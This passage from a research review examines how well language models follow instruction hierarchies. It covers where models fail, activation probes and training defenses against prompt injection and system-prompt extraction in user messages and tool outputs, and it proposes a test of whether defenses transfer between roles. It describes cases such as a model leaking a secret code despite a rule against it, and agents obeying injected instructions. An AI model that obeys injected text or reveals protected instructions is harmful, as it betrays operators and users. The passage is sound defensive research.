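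Ye and colleagues concede in their essay that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount text that sounds like reasoning, rather than to identify where it came from. If so, the models will also discount their own reasoning, making it a less reliable guide to what they do next. Ye and colleagues report no experiment testing this explanation, but one could place the same reasoning in the reasoning role and in a user message. A model that identifies roles would rely on it only in the reasoning role, while one that responds to style would discount it in both.

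### Finding the stage at which a model fails

The best evidence for the second account, in which a model perceives the role but fails to act on it, comes from ordinary conflicts between instructions that involve no imitation. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) divides following the hierarchy into three steps: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which one takes priority, and writing a reply that carries out the decision. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they reply, so a second model can read it and identify the first step that went wrong.

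They inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between conflicting system and user messages from the IHEval benchmark. In 541 cases the messages conflicted over matters like word counts and capital letters, and in 1,860 the user tried to extract protected text or override a security rule. Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all of them.

Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew longer, but the models failed in different ways. On the everyday rules, Qwen at first mostly identified both instructions but prioritized the wrong one. After more exchanges, it increasingly failed to mention the system instruction at all. Gemma changed in the same way but failed far less often. On the security rules, Qwen mainly prioritized the wrong instruction, while Claude mostly reasoned correctly and then wrote a reply that broke the rule. In one such case,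 the system message forbade revealing a secret code. The model mentioned the restriction in its reasoning, then rewrote its instructions as pseudocode for the user, including the secret code.

Misperceiving the role can't explain that failure, because the written reasoning had already reached the right decision. The category of wrong priorities doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because it includes both cases where the model attributed an instruction to the wrong source and cases where it knew the source but applied the wrong ranking. Kariyappa and Suh also acknowledge that written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes.

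A smaller experiment by Kariyappa and Suh doesn't rely on the reasoning. A system message, always at the start of the conversation, told Gemma to answer only in English, and at the end the user asked for French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time with one exchange in between, and never with eight. Yet when asked whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it answered correctly almost every time, at every length. Gemma had the information it needed to follow the hierarchy, but didn't use it unless asked. Similarly, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a readable conflict signal in a model that mostly ignores the system message.

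### A repair that makes the model check itself

Kariyappa and Suh used this observation to design two fixes that need no further training. In the first, a parallel copy of the model checks the latest message for conflicts while the main copy starts its reply. If the checker finds one, the software discards the reply and starts again with a warning. In the second, the model drafts a reply, reviews it for violations and rewrites it if necessary.

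Reviewing the draft worked best for everyday rules in long conversations, where it reduced failures by 81–99% on Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It can also catch a reply that contradicts correct reasoning, which a check of the input can't. But it made the median response to harmless requests 48% slower, compared with 17% for the parallel check. Claude's review also flagged a nonexistent conflict in 20.8% of the harmless controls for the security rules.

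The repairs were less effective against an attacker who kept revising the request. On GPT-5.3, the parallel check cut successful attacks by 45%, and the review of drafts cut them by 30%. In nearly all the attacks that still got past the parallel check, the checker had correctly flagged a conflict and the model failed despite the warning, so better detection alone would not have stopped those attacks.

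Kariyappa and Suh also tried both repairs on injections in AgentDojo's tool outputs. The attack success rate against Gemma fell from 3.69% to zero, but the other two models started at 0.53% or less, so they had little room to improve. The repairs may be less effective against imitations of a trusted role, because the checker is the same model and can make the same mistake about who is speaking.

Edelman and colleagues found evidence of that mistake. They asked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B who had sent each part of a tool result. The models misattributed every successful injection and nothing else. This is some of the clearest evidence for misperception, since a model that had identified the source correctly and followed the injection anyway should have named the right source. But the answers are easy to manipulate. When the injection also included instructions for answering questions about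 its source, Gemma misattributed almost none of the injections and Qwen only 25%, though the attacks still worked.

Text that imitated another role was less likely to mislead probes. Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on whole conversations of random tokens, rather than the single passages that Ye and colleagues used. They then compared the role a probe detected with the true role, which is always available to the software. This comparison separated imitations from clean text almost perfectly, including the imitations that had manipulated the models' answers. It can't detect injections that succeed without imitating another role.

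### From reading a role to acting on it

Some attacks succeed even though the model has noticed them. Gupta and Tembey describe an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, which examined 634 steps where an agent had read an injection and a probe had detected this. In 47.0% of these steps, the model explicitly recognized the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found that a probe could detect an attack from the early layers of Qwen3-4B, but interventions before layer 19 almost never changed whether the model complied. Noticing an attack isn't the same as knowing who wrote it, but both results show that information in the activations need not control the response.

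Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this gap in *Readable Before Actionable* by editing activations. They use "role" to mean whether a command is an instruction to carry out or data to process, such as a note to summarize. In their main probe tests, both kinds were in user messages. Probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B distinguished them with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when quotation marks and other formatting were misleading. The researchers then took pairs of requests that needed different tools and swapped only the activation component along the direction separating instructions from data. Swapping it in Qwen's layers 8 to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, but swapping it in layers 18 to 22 changed the choice 82–98% of the time.

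The second result implies that the direction must carry information besides the role, at least in the later layers. Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions from the user, yet the exchange transferred a difference between tools.

Their tests on attacks are more informative about transfer. In AgentDojo scenarios set in the chat program Slack, attacks on Qwen succeeded 34.6% of the time. Editing activations along the role direction barely changed that rate, but editing them along a direction that separated successful Slack attacks from failed ones lowered it to 21.2%. So the direction that best identifies a role may not be the one that controls how the model responds to that role.

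The effective directions also differed between channels. Yu and colleagues derived one direction from artificial tool outputs. It reduced attack success in such outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had almost no effect on attacks through Slack or the agent's stored memory. A direction derived from memory attacks reduced their success from 62.4% to 18.5% and did little in other channels. The readable signal for role depended much less on the channel. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that identified the channel, the AUROC for role fell only from 0.972 to 0.958.

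A model could thus represent the difference between instructions and data similarly across channels but respond to an attack through a different internal mechanism in each. Behavior would then transfer only partly, even if the model correctly identified who was speaking. The evidence comes from edits to models with at most 9 billion parameters, and an edit that changes a response does not show that the unedited model produces that response through the same mechanism.

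## Whether a defense built for one role protects the others

Two prompt-based defenses have already failed to carry over to other roles. Kaya and colleagues' hardened system prompts stopped users from giving a chatbot a different job but left its tools exposed, and Gros and Gleave's warning protected GPT-5.4 against text in user messages but not in tool results. Training could do better, because it might teach a model the ranking of roles instead of a reaction to one kind of text. If Premise 4 is right, a model trained to resist attacks in one role will also resist them in roles that its training left out. Testing this requires knowing which roles each study's training examples used, because improvement in a role the training covered is not evidence of transfer.

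### Conflicts that a program can grade

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow simple rules while an attacker tries to make it break them. Each task has a higher-ranking message with a rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering only in JSON, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that checks whether a reply follows the rule.

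Their definition of a correct reply goes down the ranking one role at a time. If B is the set of replies still allowed and C is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, the new allowed set is B ∩ C. If no reply is in both sets, B stays as it is. For example, if a higher-ranking rule requires JSON, a user's request for French still counts because a reply can satisfy both, but a request for plain text does not. The grading program checks only the higher-ranking rule, so it works whatever text fills the slot.

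During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails writes the message that fills the slot. It tries a draft on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, sees whether the reply passed, and revises the draft until it stops or runs out of tries. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final message several times and earns a reward for each reply that passes. The attacks get harder as training goes on because the attacker tests them on a model that keeps improving.

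A model could earn most of these rewards by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that the attacker rewrites to look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

The full training raised average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks, some of which use the same tasks as the training. Twelve of the published tests come from outside those tasks and set system, developer and user messages against each other. Their average gain was about 6 points. The gains differ by role pair:

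| Conflict | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| System over user | OpenAI's internal conversations | 84% | 95% |
| Developer over user | OpenAI's internal conversations | 83% | 95% |
| System over developer | OpenAI's internal conversations | 86% | 86% |
| Injections in tool outputs | OpenAI's internal agent test | 44% | 100% |
| Mixed, including tool outputs | CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |

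The rise from 44% to 100% would be strong evidence of transfer if the training had contained no attacks in tool outputs. But Guo and colleagues do not list the role pairs they trained on, so it is unclear whether the tool role was new to the model. Their sample tasks set a rule in a system or developer message and put the attack in a user message. Two other examples, from a discussion of grading errors, put the attack in a developer message. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a summary of the work, mentions only a "lower-privilege role".

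The model did not improve on conflicts between system and developer messages, although it still failed 14% of them, so it may not have learned a general ranking of roles. One explanation is that most training attacks came from users and taught the model to distrust users in particular, much as Kaya and colleagues' account of narrow training would predict. Another is that grading errors hid a real gain. The tests outside the training tasks often use a language model as the judge, and both judging errors that Guo and colleagues print are system-developer conflicts in which the judge wrongly declared the attacker the winner.

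Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and on 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one (52 compared with 33). This is much better evidence of robustness than results from a fixed set of attacks. However, the attackers worked on the kinds of task in IH-Challenge, while the internal test of tool outputs used fixed attacks. The perfect score on that test might not hold against people who can revise their attacks.

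### A model that had never trained on tool conflicts

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, did leave the tool role out of training. They started from 7,192 tasks in which a system message sets a checkable rule and a user message makes a request. In half of them, a language model rewrote the request to conflict with the rule. For example, the system message might require at least eight highlighted sections while the user asks for no special formatting. They trained models to reason about how the two messages relate before answering, and rewarded replies that followed the system message's rule.

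On conflicts in the IHEval benchmark, the four smaller models gained 17 to 23 points over the best untrained version. Qwen3.6-35B, which already scored 91.0%, gained only 1.5. For Qwen3-8B, Zheng and colleagues also give separate scores for two parts of the benchmark:

| IHEval conflicts, Qwen3-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All conflicts | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Conversations of several turns | 40.6% | 84.5% |
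| Tool use | 33.3% | 38.7% |

The training examples had only one user turn, so the 44-point gain in longer conversations shows that the skill carried over to a new format, but it barely carried over to the new role. The model handled 84% of the tool tasks correctly when nothing conflicted, so it could do the tasks themselves, but it still failed more than 60% of the tasks with a conflict.

Even the 5-point gain on tool use might have little to do with ranking roles. Zheng and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same number of tasks without any conflicts, and its score on all IHEval conflicts rose from 46.5% to 54.0%. Practice at following instructions alone therefore added 7.5 points, more than the full training added on tool use. They don't report that copy's tool-use score, which would show whether such practice also explains the 5-point gain.

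The test may also have put the tool role at a disadvantage. The models received a hint that the system message takes precedence over the user's, but the hint did not mention tools. Zheng and colleagues propose both a hint that ranks all three roles and training examples that include tool conflicts, but they report no results for either.

The same training made attacks less successful, although it included no safety examples. With a short safety policy in the system message, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Qwen3-8B fell from 64.1% to 41.3%, and that of attacks from a password game called TensorTrust fell from 49.1% to 32.6%. These reductions show transfer to new topics and attack styles but not to a new role, because the attacks came from the user and targeted a system message, the same role pair used in training. On Phi-4-mini-reasoning, however, the success rate of the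 TensorTrust attacks rose from 39.5% to 57.9%, while the model also became much better at answering ordinary requests in that game.

### Shortcuts that fit the training examples

A model can learn to behave correctly on every training example without learning what a role is. Wang and colleagues showed how this happened to a Llama-3-8B model they trained to treat user messages as data. The roughly 2,300 training examples were all harmless. In each one, the system message set a task, such as translation or a grammar check, and the user message contained text that could also be read as a request.

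The training seemed to work well against one set of attacks designed to extract the system message, raising resistance from 10% to 90%. But the model resisted only 33% of TensorTrust attacks. It sometimes failed on requests that looked easy, such as a user's request for a grammar check when the system message had set a different task. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers hardly changed. The model was apparently following whichever message contained the kind of task that had appeared in system messages during training.

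Adding swapped examples to the training data removed this shortcut. Resistance to TensorTrust's extraction attacks rose from 33% to 96%, and resistance to its attempts to gain access rose from 33% to 72%. But the model also relied on another shortcut. It obeyed whatever was closest to the start of the text, so harmless sentences placed before the main instruction could undo its defense. Wang and colleagues argue that fixing shortcuts one at a time leads to an endless cycle. They tested only system and user messages. A model that relies on the type of task or the distance from the start could respond to a tool output in almost any way, depending on the output's content and position.

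### Training on instructions that process each other

The training data in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) rules out the shortcut based on the type of task. One language model generated text-processing instructions, such as reversing a message or putting it in capitals, and another checked them. The researchers kept 99 and paired them so that each instruction applies to the message containing the other. If the system message asks for the user message in reverse and the user message asks for the system message in capitals, the correct reply is the user's sentence spelled backward. A program computes the correct and incorrect replies. Each of the 9,544 pairs also appears with the two instructions swapped, so the type of task doesn't indicate which instruction to follow.

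The training used only system and user messages, but the tests included instructions injected into tool results. Chen and colleagues measure conflict resistance, which is a model's score on the main task with a conflict divided by its score on the same task without one. The training raised average conflict resistance by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B, and all ten categories improved on both models. In one example, a README file returned by a tool contained an instruction to run an installation command. Qwen tried to run the command before training, but afterward it summarized the files and asked the user first.

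This is the best evidence so far for premise 4. In the training examples, user messages were always material to process, but in a tool injection the user's message is the instruction to follow. A model that had only learned to ignore users would have become worse at handling tool injections, so these models must have learned something about how two messages relate.

That something could still be the order of the messages. The system message came before the user message in training, just as the user's request normally comes before a tool result. A model that applies the earlier instruction to the later text would succeed in both cases without using the role labels. Swapping the instructions doesn't rule this out, because the system message still comes first. Wang and colleagues' model relied on position after that kind of swap. The difference may not matter in ordinary conversations, but it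 would if an application retrieved documents before the user's request.

Chen and colleagues' results look much better than Zheng and colleagues' small gain on tool use, though the models, tests and measures differ. The type of conflict may also explain part of the difference. Most of Zheng and colleagues' training conflicts concern the form of an answer, while Chen and colleagues' examples teach the model to treat a whole message as data even if it reads like an instruction, which is also what resisting a prompt injection requires. When Chen and colleagues added their examples to the older kind of system-user conflicts, average conflict resistance rose by a further 18.0 points on Qwen and 10.5 on Gemma. They did not test attacks adapted to the trained models, and they say the gains might not hold against such attacks.

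### Marking the role on every token

*ChatInject* (2025) found that imitating role markers in a tool output can undo defenses that depend on roles. Some researchers therefore have the software attach the role to every token as a number or vector, instead of marking only the edges of each message. An attacker can't change that number or vector by writing text.

Wang and colleagues changed the numbers that encode each token's position. They left a gap of 256 or 512 between the last system token and the first user token, kept the order within each message, and fine-tuned the model with the new numbers. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the unswapped examples, this raised resistance to TensorTrust's extraction attacks from 33% to 62% on Llama and from 70% to 92% on Gemma-2-9B. Resistance to the attempts to gain access rose less, from 33% to 37% on Llama and from 37% to 50% on Gemma-2-9B.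 Wang and colleagues did not try a second gap for tool results.

Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, tested a more elaborate design on Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier method, Instructional Segment Embedding, adds one fixed vector to every token with the same role. Ma and colleagues add a second vector that depends on the content. The model first summarizes each message separately, so that an injected instruction can't affect how it reads the user's request, and then combines the summaries. The input for each token becomes

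token vector + role vector + α × context vector,

where the model learns the weight α during training.

Their experiments have three levels: instructions, data or tool results, and the model's own replies. They merged system and user messages into the first level, so the results say nothing about conflicts between those two. One benchmark puts the attack in a block of data after a single instruction, and the other puts it in the last tool result of a longer conversation. These are the attack success rates, with the data-block figures averaged over four kinds of attack:

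| Training examples | Design | Block of data | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | Message markers only | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| No attacks | Fixed role vector | 33.4% | 57.5% |
| No attacks | Ma and colleagues' design | 26.3% | 44.9% |
| Some attacks | Message markers only | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| Some attacks | Fixed role vector | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Some attacks | Ma and colleagues' design | 1.7% | 1.3% |

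When the training data contained no attacks, the fixed role vector lowered the success rate of attacks in a block of data by 17 points but made no difference for attacks in a tool result. So a design that helps with one kind of outside text may not help with another, even when both have the same authority. Ma and colleagues' design helped with both, but 45% of attacks in tool results still succeeded.

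Including attacks in the training data made a much larger difference for tool results, where it cut the attack success rate from 56.7% to 4.3% with message markers alone. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model for each benchmark on examples of the same kind as its tests, so this drop doesn't show transfer. They could have tested transfer by taking the model trained on blocks of data and attacking it through tool results. Every test attack also asked the model to print the same harmless word, so it is unclear how well the defense would work against attacks that request different actions.

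### Privilege levels written into the prompt

Five roles may be too few for an agent that reads a company's settings, a user's saved preferences, instruction files and messages from other agents. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, propose separating authority from the role label. The application tags each instruction with a privilege number and states at the top of the prompt that the lowest number takes precedence. If the settings specify four spaces of indentation at level 2 and an instruction file specifies tabs at level 4, the model should use four spaces. A shop that pastes reviews into its system prompt could in principle mark them as less privileged than its own text.

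Zhang and colleagues tested models on 853 coding and writing tasks with up to 12 levels. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed only about 40% of the tasks, but one broken instruction fails a whole task. A coding task has six winning style instructions on average, so a model that followed each of them 86% of the time, independently, would satisfy all six only 40% of the time (0.86^6 ≈ 0.40). A model can therefore score low while making mostly correct choices. The models' scores also fell by more than 8% when only the format of the tags changed, which is more worrying because the ranking stayed the same.

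These results aren't direct evidence about transfer between roles. All the conflicting instructions in a task are in the same message, and therefore the same role, and none of them is an attack. As a defense, the method has the same weakness as role markers, because the tags are ordinary text. An attacker could give text in a web page a high privilege by adding a tag, unless the application removes such tags.

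### How to test whether a defense transfers

None of these studies trains a model on one role pair, holds out another and lets attackers adapt to both. Zheng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues held out the tool role but used fixed tests. Guo and colleagues let people adapt their attacks, but on the kinds of task used in training.

A trial could start with three copies of one model. The first gets no extra training, the second trains on conflicts between system and user messages, and the third trains on the same number of conflicts between user messages and tool results. Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the rates at which attacks in tool results succeed against the three copies. The share of the protection that transfers is then

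(a₀ − a₁) / (a₀ − a₂).

Suppose attacks through the tool role succeed 40% of the time against the copy without defense training, 30% against the copy trained on system-user conflicts, and 5% against the copy trained on the tool role itself. Training on system-user conflicts lowered the rate by 10 points, while training on the tool role lowered it by 35, so about 29% of the protection transferred. Without the third copy, a researcher couldn't tell whether a 10-point drop was most of what training could achieve or only a small part of it. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30% at the 5% significance level would require about 350 independent attacks on each copy. Attacking all three copies through user messages as well would show whether protection also transfers in the other direction.

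Both role pairs should use the same requests, which the system message forbids. Some trials should instead put the request in a role with the authority to make it, which would catch models that refuse everything. Others should vary the attack's position, which would catch models that have learned order instead of roles.

Attackers should search for attacks separately in each role, with equal effort, as in Gros and Gleave's experiment. They should also search separately against each copy, because attacks developed against the untrained copy would make any defense look better than it is. The researcher should report success per attempt as well as per task, because Guo and colleagues' attackers tried more often against the stronger model.

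If protection transfers against fixed attacks but disappears once attackers adapt to the tool role, the model has probably learned to recognize certain attacks wherever they appear. If the protection survives adaptive attacks and changes of position, and the model still follows the same requests from roles with authority, training has taught it a ranking of roles that it can apply to a role it never trained on.
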